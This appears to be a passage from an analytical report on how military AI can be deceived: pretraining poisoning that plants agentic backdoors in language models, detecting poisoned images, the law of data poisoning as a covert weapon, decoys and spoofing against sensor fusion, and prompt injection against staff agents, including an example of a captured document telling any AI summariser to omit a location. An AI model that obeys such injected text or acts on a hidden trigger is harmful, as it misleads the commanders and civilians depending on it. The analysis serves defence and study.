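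In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, which Souly and colleagues hadn't done. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when it saw a file path containing a certain company's name. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the largest model did this at least once for 92.7 per cent of the requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

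The figure for the largest model was only 10.5 per cent with a less effective trigger, a string of rare symbols. Cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced it to 1.4 per cent, though that result comes from a single training run. The company-name trigger is still a concern for armed forces because it appears in the victim's own files. A military counterpart might be the name of a strait that seldom appears in reports until a war begins there.

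The experiments gave conflicting results for larger models. Hu and colleagues found them more vulnerable after the later training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that they retained less of the poison's effect. Graf's poison was meant to make a model prefer one company to another, with no trigger. Clean training could easily dilute a general preference like that, but it contains no examples of what to do when a secret trigger appears, so it may leave a backdoor intact. Both groups used models far smaller than today's best, so it isn't safe to assume that either result applies to those.

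Research on detectors is less advanced. Liezenga and colleagues warned that clean-label attacks would be far more dangerous than BadDet if they worked on detectors, since they need less poison and are harder to see. Some already exist. *CIS-BA* (2025) cites one that makes detectors miss objects, and *DETOUR* (2026) also lists a clean-label attack. Researchers have used a T-shirt and a basketball as physical triggers. But according to *BadDet+* (2026), earlier work found that triggers added to images digitally, as in the TNO study, carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. Mud, shadow and viewing angle would presumably also make a square painted on a launcher less reliable as a trigger.

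### Looking for the poison

The TNO team also built a tool to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds grass, sky and vehicles fairly well because its training data contains many examples of them. It rebuilds a strange coloured square badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, is large there.

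The tool averages this error over every 25-by-25-pixel window in the image and takes the highest average as the image's score. Averaging over the whole image would hide a small patch among thousands of well-rebuilt pixels. The tool flags the image if its score is above a chosen percentile of the scores for windows from images known to be clean. Liezenga and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

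They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. On the military images, their tool scored 0.941, PAD, a method for locating suspicious patches, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, scored 0.538. PaDiM probably failed because photographs of vehicles vary more than products on an assembly line, which look nearly identical. PAD was almost as good as the new tool on these images, but it was much worse on the two sets of everyday photographs and far slower.

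A tool with an AUROC of 0.941 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and the tool catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag 45 poisoned images and 995 clean ones. The developers can inspect these 1,040 images by hand instead of all 10,000. If they delete them without inspection, they may lose many of their most unusual pictures, such as those of well-camouflaged launchers, and five poisoned images will remain.

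Small patches are a more serious weakness. On everyday photographs, with the same 25-pixel window, the tool's AUROC fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for those 10 pixels wide, little better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could do much harm. But in their own attack experiments at 30 per cent poisoning, the highest success rates came from a 15-pixel square for one detector and a 10-pixel square for the other. The tool would miss these attacks whether the squares or the false labels did the damage, because it can barely detect squares that small and doesn't check labels.

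The tool also needs some images known to be clean, though 99 were enough for the military set. It looks for patches, so it would probably miss subtler clean-label changes. The team added its patches digitally and hasn't shown that the tool works on painted ones, or that removing the flagged images produces a reliable detector.

A defender can also try to work out the rule that triggers a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to teach a language model a trigger with how many a defender needs to work it out. The two numbers were nearly the same throughout. The triggers required up to ten phrases to appear together, and with ten phrases most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. An attacker therefore can't easily hide a trigger by making it more complicated, because that also makes it harder to teach. But the defender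 needs examples labelled as triggered or not, and an army that doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to collect them.

### Poisoning as a covert weapon

Probasco and Bresnick argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could have profound implications for civilian data. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, had already urged the United States to adopt this strategy. He proposed conducting it as covert action, which under US law requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

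Poisoning is attractive because it can weaken an enemy's forces before a war without anyone firing a shot. It is also fairly cheap, while the enemy has to pay to search all its data. It may work even if the enemy finds out, because officers who no longer trust their software may go back to slower methods. Hershkovitz adds that poison can lie dormant until a crisis and that defenders can't be sure whether their data contains any.

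The main practical difficulty is access. Conti thinks a compromised engineer on the enemy's side would have the best chance of success, but calls this the hardest and riskiest option. That engineer could also copy the model or report on its weaknesses, and an intelligence service might prefer that to an act of sabotage it can't test. Relying on the poison to work on the first day of a war would be a large gamble. There is also little experience to draw on. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, and none involved a military model.

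Retaliation is another problem. Conti concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its defence systems use open, commercial and foreign data. If poisoning became normal practice, the United States could have the most to lose, because it may well rely on outside data more than any other country.

The first legal objection is that the errors could harm civilians. Conti recommends that planners follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when they don't strictly apply. Operations should affect only military systems, and triggers should work only in clearly defined military situations. But the TNO experiment suggests that the effect can be hard to confine. Its poison pushed everything toward the label "military truck", including images without the trigger, and one of the dataset's three object types was the civilian car. A targeting model with that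 fault could mistake a family's car for a military truck and attack it. Conti warns that the enemy might then blame the United States, and the accusation would be at least partly fair if the poison had caused the error.

Poisoning public data is even harder to justify, because a corrupted collection of photographs reaches everyone who downloads it, including carmakers, hospitals and the attacker's own allies. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study in which small changes to medical data skewed a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous at the wrong dose. An operation confined to a closed military dataset would avoid most of this harm, but it would need an insider, who is hard to recruit.

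Lawyers also disagree about whether data counts as an "object" in the law of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it didn't. On that view, the rule against attacking civilian objects doesn't directly protect civilian data, although other rules may apply if corrupting the data injures people. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that data is an object, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* agrees. Civilian data would then be protected, while military data, such as a digital weapons log, would be a lawful target.

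Much of the data that armed forces use also serves civilians. According to Sherman (2026), US Central Command has received reports of an adversary using commercial location data from mobile devices to target American forces in the Middle East. Sherman thinks the adversary is probably Iran. The *Data as a Military Objective* article suggests that a commercial database could become a military objective if an enemy used it to find soldiers and their families. Falsifying the phone locations might save soldiers' lives, but every other customer would receive the false locations too. Military and civilian data also often share storage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that military targets become harder to separate from civilian ones as both kinds of work move into the same cloud systems.

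## Deceiving sensors and the software that combines them

An enemy can also fool software whose training data and records are clean by controlling what its sensors observe. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, should protect against this because a trick that works on a camera may fail on a radar. But if the same deception works on all the sensors, fusion can make the software more confident in the false answer than it would be with any single sensor.

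### How fusion software reaches an answer

Fusion software first has to work out which reports concern the same object. Suppose it predicts that the missile launcher is at a certain point on a road, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 metres, and a radar report arrives with a typical error of 40 metres. The combined error is 50 metres (√(30² + 40²)). Engineers often set the cut-off for a match at about three times the combined error. If the report is 120 metres from the predicted point, or 2.4 times the combined error, the software would probably match it to the launcher. At 200 metres, or four times the combined error, it would probably add a second object to the map.

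The software then combines the matched reports, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, which is why engineers call it the inverse-variance average. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with errors σ₁ and σ₂, the estimate is

(x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its own error is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Two sensors that each have an error of 10 metres give a combined estimate with an error of about 7. No other weighted average does better, provided that the sensors err independently, neither is biased and the stated errors are true.

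Finally, the software updates its belief about what the object is. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the object is a launcher ÷ probability of the report if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a sensor reports "launcher" for 90 per cent of launchers and 9 per cent of other objects, the ratio is 10, and each such report multiplies the odds by 10. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

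### Three reports from one decoy

Suppose that, before any sensor reports, the odds that an object is a real launcher are 1 to 100. A camera, a radar and a radio receiver then each report a launcher, and each report multiplies the odds by 10. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,000, to 10 to 1, and the software calculates a 91 per cent probability that the launcher is real. But if a single decoy could have caused all three reports, the second and third add no evidence. The odds then rise only to 1 to 10, and the probability should be 9 per cent.

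TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in Germany that used a ruse of this kind. Soldiers put radio emitters next to inflatable guns and kept the real artillery well hidden elsewhere. The emitters sent a signal that the opposing force was known to be looking for. An analyst who saw a gun where a receiver had located what seemed to be a gun battery's radio would have had two matching reports, both produced by the same ruse.

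Three agreeing reports look the same whether or not they share a cause, so the software can't use the reports alone to distinguish the two cases. It can allow for a shared cause by treating "decoy" as a separate explanation. Suppose that of the 100 other objects for every launcher, 96 are ordinary trucks and four are decoys, and that each sensor reports a decoy as a launcher as often as it correctly reports a real one. Three reports of a launcher nearly rule out the ordinary trucks, but they can't separate the launcher from the four decoys. The probability of a real launcher is then just under 20 per cent, and adding more sensors of the same quality can't raise it above 20 per cent. That limit depends on how many decoys the enemy has put out, which the sensors don't measure.

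A clear sighting can be evidence against a real target. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian troops were leaving dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that were much better concealed. If a drone spots 90 per cent of the dummies but only 30 per cent of the hidden launchers, spotting an object cuts the odds that it is a real launcher rather than a dummy to a third of what they were. Software that learned its likelihood ratios in peacetime, when nobody was displaying dummies, would wrongly become more confident that it had found a real launcher.

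### A false reading with a small claimed error

Position estimates can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a working sensor reads 0 with an error of 10, and a spoofed one reads 100 with a reported error of 5. If the software weights each reading by the inverse square of its error, the weights are 1/100 and 1/25, so the spoofed reading counts four times as much and the weighted average is 80. The same formula gives this average an error of only 4.5, smaller than either sensor's. The true value is near 0, so the combined estimate is much less accurate than the working sensor's reading but appears more precise. If the spoofed sensor reported an error of 1, the average would be 99.

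A consistency check can catch this. Given their stated errors, the two readings should typically differ by about 11 (√(10² + 5²)). They differ by 100, almost nine times as much, so the software can raise an alarm. But with only two sensors, it can't tell which is wrong, so it still can't give a commander a reliable position.

Adding a third sensor helps if the software takes the median, the middle of the three readings, instead of the weighted average. If the third sensor isn't spoofed and reads 3 with an error of 10, the weighted average is still 67, but the median is 3. The median doesn't depend on the sensors' stated errors, so an attacker can't give a spoofed sensor more influence by making its stated error small. When no sensor is spoofed and all three are equally accurate, though, the median's typical error is about 16 per cent larger than the average's.

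More generally, if more than half the readings are genuine, false ones can shift the median but can't push it outside the range of the genuine readings. If half or more are false, the median can fall outside that range. For example, if two of the three sensors falsely read 100, the median is also 100, and the software may reject the third sensor as faulty even though its reading is genuine.

An attacker can also keep false readings within the limits of a consistency check. In the example with two sensors, a check that allows three times the expected difference accepts any gap up to about 33. A spoofed reading of 30 would pass, and the weighted average would move to 24. Tightening the limit catches smaller deceptions but causes more false alarms, and a crew that hears them every hour may switch the check off.

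None of these methods helps against a good decoy. Taking the median relies on properly working sensors giving roughly the right answer, but a properly working radar and camera can both accurately measure an object built to look like a launcher. Sensors that feed the same recognition model also shouldn't count as separate votes.

### The Zhurihe exercise

Decoys can also make an enemy reveal its own position. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, which T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence office, lists among the PLA's main training sites. The Blue Force, which plays the enemy, opened fire at night on the Red Force's artillery. Plumes rose from the batteries, and the attack seemed to have worked. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that more than half of Blue's fire units had already been destroyed.

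The Red commander said afterwards that he had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real batteries. Blue wasted its shells and, by firing, showed Red where its own guns were.

The account comes from Chinese military media, which have an interest in showing clever commanders and realistic training. It omits how many decoys Red used, which sensors Blue had, and whether the software itself misidentified the decoys or Blue's officers would have been fooled even without it. Umpires also decided who had been destroyed. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the PLA trains for this kind of deception, but weak evidence of how often it would work against American software.

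The same trick works on a much smaller scale and without AI. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, describes a fake radio call in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). One night in January 2025, Maurin's unit didn't know whether Ukraine still held a trench its men were due to occupy. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin radioed for help and pretended to be inside the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leave a bunker with a third, unarmed person and start checking the trench. By sending them to investigate, the Russians revealed that they held the trench.

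American forces appear to be using flying decoys over Iran for a similar purpose. In September 2026, Newdick and Rogoway reported wreckage that is the clearest evidence so far of their use there (*ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, 2026). They link this use to the need to keep watch on Iran's damaged air defences. When an air defence crew turns on its radar to track a decoy, it shows the enemy where the radar is and how it operates.

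### Decoys in recent wars

Decoys fooled aircrews long before anyone trained a model to recognise tanks. NATO pilots in the Kosovo war of 1999 believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and gun-camera footage seemed to confirm it. Months later, a NATO team on the ground confirmed 93 hits and 26 tanks completely destroyed, according to Just Security. Decoys were one cause of the difference, along with movement at night and the difficulty of judging damage from high altitude, so it doesn't measure how well the decoys alone worked.

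Iran seems to have done something similar in 2026. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* summarises a *New York Times* report on American intelligence assessments. Many of the sites US forces hit may have held dummy installations, which made it harder to estimate how much of Iran's missile force was left. A strike on a dummy counts towards the campaign's total like a strike on a real launcher. It also corrupts the last step of the kill chain, because software that mistakes the burnt-out decoy for a destroyed launcher may remove the launcher from the target list while the real one is still hidden nearby.

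The United States and Israel used decoys too. Before the first strikes, they set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at their bases and moved armoured vehicles towards secondary targets, according to Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets*. They did this to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite images. At the same time, President Trump spoke publicly of progress in negotiations. This resembles Russian reflexive control, since the false images supported a conclusion that Iran's leaders already had some reason to draw.

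Stories about decoys also need checking. Satellite images that spread online in 2026 seemed to show aircraft silhouettes that Iran had painted on the ground to attract bombs. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that AI had generated the images. They carried a hidden watermark identifying them as synthetic, and no Iranian authority had confirmed painting decoys. An intelligence system that collects social media posts could have recorded a decoy programme that may never have existed.

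Russia uses decoys on the largest scale. Since 2024 it has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine. They look enough like armed Shaheds on radar that air defence crews have to treat them as threats. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, though a Ukrainian news report Maurin links to puts the share at about 40 per cent.

The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, whereas a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. If an attack includes 50 decoys at $10,000 each and the defender fires one $500,000 missile at each, the defender spends $25 million to destroy $500,000 worth of decoys. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones such as the $2,500 Sting. If one Sting is enough for each decoy, destroying all 50 costs $125,000, a quarter of what the decoys cost. Ukraine has also built long-range decoys to exhaust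 Russian air defences.

These cases show that decoys waste ammunition and confuse damage estimates, but not how often they fooled AI rather than a person. Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but calls the effect on automated classifiers a proposal rather than an observed result. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

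Speed makes the problem worse whether a person or a program identifies the target. In *Like Moths to a False Flame* (2025), the US Army captain Paul Dolan writes that sensors and weapons in Ukraine are so closely connected that detection often leads to immediate attack. If checking a suspected decoy from another angle takes ten minutes, a force that prides itself on striking within five will usually skip the check.

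### False positions

False satellite-navigation signals undermine fusion without imitating any target. A drone locates a launcher by adding the direction and distance its sensors measure to its own position. If the false signals shift the drone's calculated position 500 metres east, its camera, radar and heat sensor will all place the launcher 500 metres too far east. Because the error is the same for all three, comparing them will not reveal it.

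A second drone outside the spoofed area would report the launcher at its true position. Fusion software might then show two launchers where there is one. Worse, it might match the first drone's report to a civilian truck near the false position. The second drone's report could also help the software detect the error, as could a navigation method that doesn't use satellites.

Most of the public evidence on spoofing comes from civilian ships, because they broadcast their positions. A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 hot spots for GPS spoofing, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, cites the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* off Jeddah in May 2025 as an example of the danger. When a ship broadcasts a false position, that position also enters any military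 map that uses these broadcasts to track shipping.

The Iran war involved both jamming and spoofing. LKZ's *GPS-Störungen* (2026), a German news explainer, describes the use of satellite navigation to deceive enemies and the dangers for sailors and pilots who aren't involved. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that in November 2026 jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Those skills also help against spoofing, but only if the crew routinely compares the satellite position with something else, such as the bearing of a lighthouse.

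### Experiments on cameras, radar and lidar

Controlled experiments on fused sensors mostly use software for self-driving cars, because researchers can download the models and the recordings. Many of these cars carry lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a 3D cloud of points. Researchers have mostly attacked one sensor at a time. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, lists at least 40 papers on cameras, lidar or radar alone before covering fusion.

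*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five systems that combine a camera with radar. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. The researchers corrupted either the camera images or the radar data in real driving recordings, but never both. They tried eight changes to the images, mostly kinds of blur, and three to the radar data: wrong distances, false points and missing points. The table, calculated from their results, gives the fall in accuracy for each detector and the rise in average error for each distance system.

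| System | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | False radar points added (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | 20% lower accuracy | 25% lower | 4% lower | 2% lower |
| CRN (detection) | 14% lower accuracy | 25% lower | 8% lower | 7% lower |
| RC-PDA (distance) | 48% larger error | 175% larger | 21% larger | 2% larger |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | 251% larger error | 412% larger | 13% larger | 2% larger |
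| DORN (distance) | 104% larger error | 333% larger | 17% larger | 1% larger |

Blurring the camera did far more damage than corrupting the radar. The 251 per cent figure, which Zhou and colleagues cite as evidence that even the weakest attack is severe, comes from the worst of the three distance systems. The table uses the more accurate of their two sets of camera results for RC-PDA. Some of the radar effects are too small to mean much. With 10 per cent false points added, both detectors scored slightly better than with clean data.

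The radar attacks did little damage partly because the systems hardly rely on radar. The detectors typically propose objects from the camera image first, keep only the radar points that match a proposal, and give doubtful points less weight. This filters out false radar points, but the radar then can't easily correct the camera's errors. A buyer might count two sensors when the software relies mainly on the camera and uses the radar only to support it.

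Military systems could have the opposite weakness. A warship's software probably relies mainly on radar because cameras have too short a range, so false radar echoes might do as much harm there as blur did in this experiment. The sizes of the attacks also aren't comparable, because nobody can say whether strong blur is harder to cause than a 200 per cent error in radar distances. The experiment measured only whether the software got worse in general, but an enemy would often prefer to make it detect a particular object in a particular place.

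Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to do that by putting the same false object in the data from two sensors. They took 400 recorded driving scenes and added a car to half and a pedestrian to the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. Each false object appeared at matching positions in the camera image and the lidar points. An attack counted as successful if the software detected the right kind of object in roughly the right place with a confidence score above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5 per cent), including 176 of the 200 with a false car and 166 of the 200 with a false pedestrian.

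This result shows that consistency between sensors does not prove that an object exists, but it probably overstates how easy the attack would be. Khan and Hasan edited the recordings and assumed that an attacker could deceive the physical sensors equally well. A real attacker would need to deceive a moving camera and a moving lidar within about a tenth of a second of each other and keep the two illusions aligned, despite sunlight and noise. The false objects also came from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, so a detector that finds 88 per cent of the pasted cars is working much as its designers intended.

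It is also unclear how much the agreement between the sensors mattered. PointPillars, the detector at the end of the software, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the detections may have depended mostly on the lidar points. The fake pedestrians that the detector accepted had a median score of only 0.56. A threshold slightly above that would have rejected about half of them, but also missed some real ones.

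Other researchers have built physical objects that fool several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled a camera and a lidar together and escaped detection by every fusion system tested. In 2022 another group used only false lidar signals to compromise all eight widely used perception programs it tested, some of which also used a camera. A 2024 study attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object.

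The disguised vehicles in *PLA Daily*'s article on counter-AI warfare are the military version of this idea. But *Agent-OBJ* (2026), which uses AI to design such objects, acknowledges that attacking all the sensors in a fused system is harder than attacking one. Its method needs only the target software's confidence scores, and the objects it produces also fool other detectors. An enemy without a copy of the target software might therefore practise on a similar system, though with less certainty about the result.

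None of these experiments used military sensors. A car's software has to identify common objects tens of metres away in a fraction of a second. A drone may watch a launcher from several kilometres away for an hour, which gives it fewer pixels of the target but many more chances to detect something odd. The success rates therefore don't measure the chance of fooling a targeting system in a war.

### What more sensors and AI can do about it

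Adding different types of sensor usually makes deception more expensive. Suppose a cheap decoy passes for a launcher on any one type of sensor 70 per cent of the time, a real launcher passes 95 per cent of the time, and for both, passing one test doesn't affect the chance of passing another. The decoy will pass on four types only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), and the real launcher 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Agreement among all four sensors would then be substantial evidence against a decoy, while a pass on one would be very little evidence.

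Decoy makers can respond by imitating more signatures. Defense One found Chinese companies advertising camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visual sensors at once, and a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. A decoy designed to pass all four tests may pass them together, so the 24 per cent figure no longer applies. But it should cost more than a plain inflatable, and an army that can afford 1,000 plain inflatables may be able to afford only 100 of the better decoys. The defender therefore gains from having more sensors even if they never expose one of the better decoys, because it faces fewer decoys overall.

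AI can also look for signs that a target is false. A model can compare hours of video and detect that a launcher never moves, leaves no tracks and receives no fuel. Analysts have always looked for such clues, but software can check every suspected launcher in a province. CSET found PLA requests for AI to recognise camouflaged people, combine a target's movements as seen from several viewpoints, and help missiles pick out targets from background clutter. Defense One cites a 2024 Chinese study on how underwater drones could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. These requests and designs show interest, but not how often the software would be right.

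Even an imperfect decoy detector can be useful. In the earlier case, with one launcher for every four decoys, three agreeing sensors left the probability of a real launcher at about 20 per cent. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of the decoys and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the launchers. It then accepts 0.9 launchers for every 0.4 decoys, so the probability that an accepted object is a launcher rises to 69 per cent. If the enemy changes its decoys and the detector recognises only half of them, that probability falls to 31 per cent.

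Maurin expects this kind of cycle. A new decoy may work briefly when first used, but once an opponent has confirmed examples, it can train its software to recognise them. As with other attacks, an army may therefore save its best decoys for when they matter most.

A decoy detector also gives the enemy something new to exploit. If launcher crews learn which features lead the software to reject an object as a decoy, they can give a real launcher those features so that the software rejects it too.

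Forged data needs a different defence. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn that generative AI can now produce lidar or heat readings that are consistent with the laws of physics and get past standard anomaly detectors. They conclude that detection alone isn't enough and recommend verifying where data came from. If every sensor signs its readings with a secret key, software can reject forged readings inserted in transit. Signatures don't protect against a physical decoy, because a genuine sensor did observe it.

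The time available also limits the choice of defence. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective switch in a power grid that must act within four milliseconds, while one method of authenticating a recording needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. An air defence crew facing a missile can likewise use only the quickest checks, but planners choosing a fixed target a week ahead can wait for another satellite pass or send someone to look.

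How certain a force must be of its targets depends partly on how many weapons it has. If five objects look like launchers and only one is real, a force with thousands of cheap drones can attack all five, as long as it is sure none of them is a civilian truck. A force with 50 expensive missiles would run out after ten such groups by attacking every object, and would destroy at most ten launchers. CSET recommends that the United States invest in its own deception to counter China's growing network of sensors. American forces in the western Pacific could then make the PLA's missile crews waste missiles on decoys in the same way.

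## Corrupting the advice that AI gives commanders

A decoy can make software mislabel one object. In a decision support system, that label may become part of a recommendation to strike a building within the hour, and the officer who approves the strike may never see the original image. An enemy can also bypass the sensors and feed the system false text, such as social media posts, radio conversations or documents.

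### From a false report to a recommendation

Suppose the missile launcher's crew wants American forces to waste their bombs on an empty depot 5 km away. Someone posts online that soldiers have moved a missile into the depot, and a radio operator mentions the move in a call that the Americans will probably intercept.

When an analyst at headquarters asks the software where the launchers near the port are, the software first retrieves relevant documents. A common method turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. This finds documents about launchers near the port whether or not they are true, so a false report that uses the analysts' own terms may rank above a true but vague one.

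A language model then condenses the documents into a paragraph. The intercepted call said that the launcher "may have moved", but the summary might say that it has moved. Later steps can drop such caveats too. If each of five steps keeps a caveat nine times in ten, the caveat reaches the commander 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

One source can also look like several. A local news site repeats the post, an ally's liaison officer forwards the article, and an analyst in another unit writes a report based on it. The search then finds four documents. Suppose the odds that the depot held a launcher were initially 1 to 20, and a single report of this quality multiplies them by 4. Counting the story once raises the probability to 17 per cent, but counting it as four independent reports raises it to 93 per cent. If the staff save the summary in the same database, tomorrow's search may return it as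 a fifth source. People and AI models reword text as they pass it on, so these copies are harder to recognise than duplicate sensor readings.

Next, the software ranks the targets. Suppose it multiplies each target's value by the probability that the target is really there. A fuel dump worth 5 points, with a probability of 95 per cent, scores 4.75. A launcher depot worth 10 points scores 4 at a probability of 40 per cent and 6 at 60 per cent. To move the depot above the fuel dump, the enemy only has to push the depot's probability past 47.5 per cent.

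In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe what an analyst might then see as a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Even an accurate confidence level can mislead if it covers only one of the conditions a strike depends on. The screen may show 80 per cent for the launcher's presence, but the strike may also depend on the launcher staying put and on the building being empty of civilians. If each of these three conditions is 80 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 51 per cent. Some displays use colours instead of numbers. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the Gospel, an Israeli targeting system, uses colour-coded indicators for collateral damage, and argues that people can mistake such confident output for definitive guidance when it is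 a statistical prediction.

In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, new intelligence suggests that the target is about to leave. The analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already nearby, which carry a weapon with a larger blast radius. An enemy could also plant that intelligence. It would shorten the review and rule out the safer weapons without changing anything about the target.

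The method has much in common with Russian reflexive control. Pfaff points out that when staff can't compare an AI's output with reality, their trust depends almost entirely on how well the output matches their experience. A false story that fits what they already expect is therefore the most likely to be believed. But the enemy can't be sure of the result, because true reports may outweigh the false ones, or the staff may send a drone to the depot and find it empty.

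### Agents that read hostile text

Armed forces are starting to use language models as agents, which can not only answer questions but also search databases, send messages or run programs. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool and continuing concerns about how to govern software agents. Language models are now widely available to American staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini.

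A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow the instructions and treat the material as information, but nothing strictly separates the two. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding hostile instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a document that an enemy leaves to be captured might include a line telling any AI that summarises it to leave out one location. Unlike a false report, an injected instruction doesn't have to be believable to work, because it acts on the software, and a person may never read the original document.

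Most of the public evidence comes from civilian products. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a single e-mail make it leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. In a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran that year, participants made 1.8 million injection attempts against 22 leading agents, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3 per cent) succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

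An enemy attacking a headquarters would probably do worse, because it wouldn't learn the result of each attempt and newer models may resist better. There seem to be no published success rates for military agents. A closed network also keeps many attackers out, but some of the six million pages that Maven takes in each day come from outside. If one page in a million contained an injection, Maven would take in six every day.

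The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only drafts summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can edit the target list can change what the whole headquarters sees. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from its networks and act automatically against hackers. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official's worry about vulnerable agents: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." If an injection made such an agent treat friendly computers as hostile, it might disconnect its own headquarters, as enemy jamming would.

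Agents can also pass errors to one another without any injection. Suppose one agent reads the reports, a second ranks the targets, a third drafts the plan and a fourth checks it. The first reads an intercepted call and writes that a launcher is "probably" in a depot. The second drops the "probably" and records the depot as the launcher's location. The fourth confirms that the plan suits a launcher in the depot. All four agree, but only the first has read the call. The fourth would be a much better check if it also had to read the call, and better still if it ran a different model.

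### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Air defence crews have made both mistakes. In 2003 a Patriot operator trusted a wrong classification and approved the shot at a British Tornado. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

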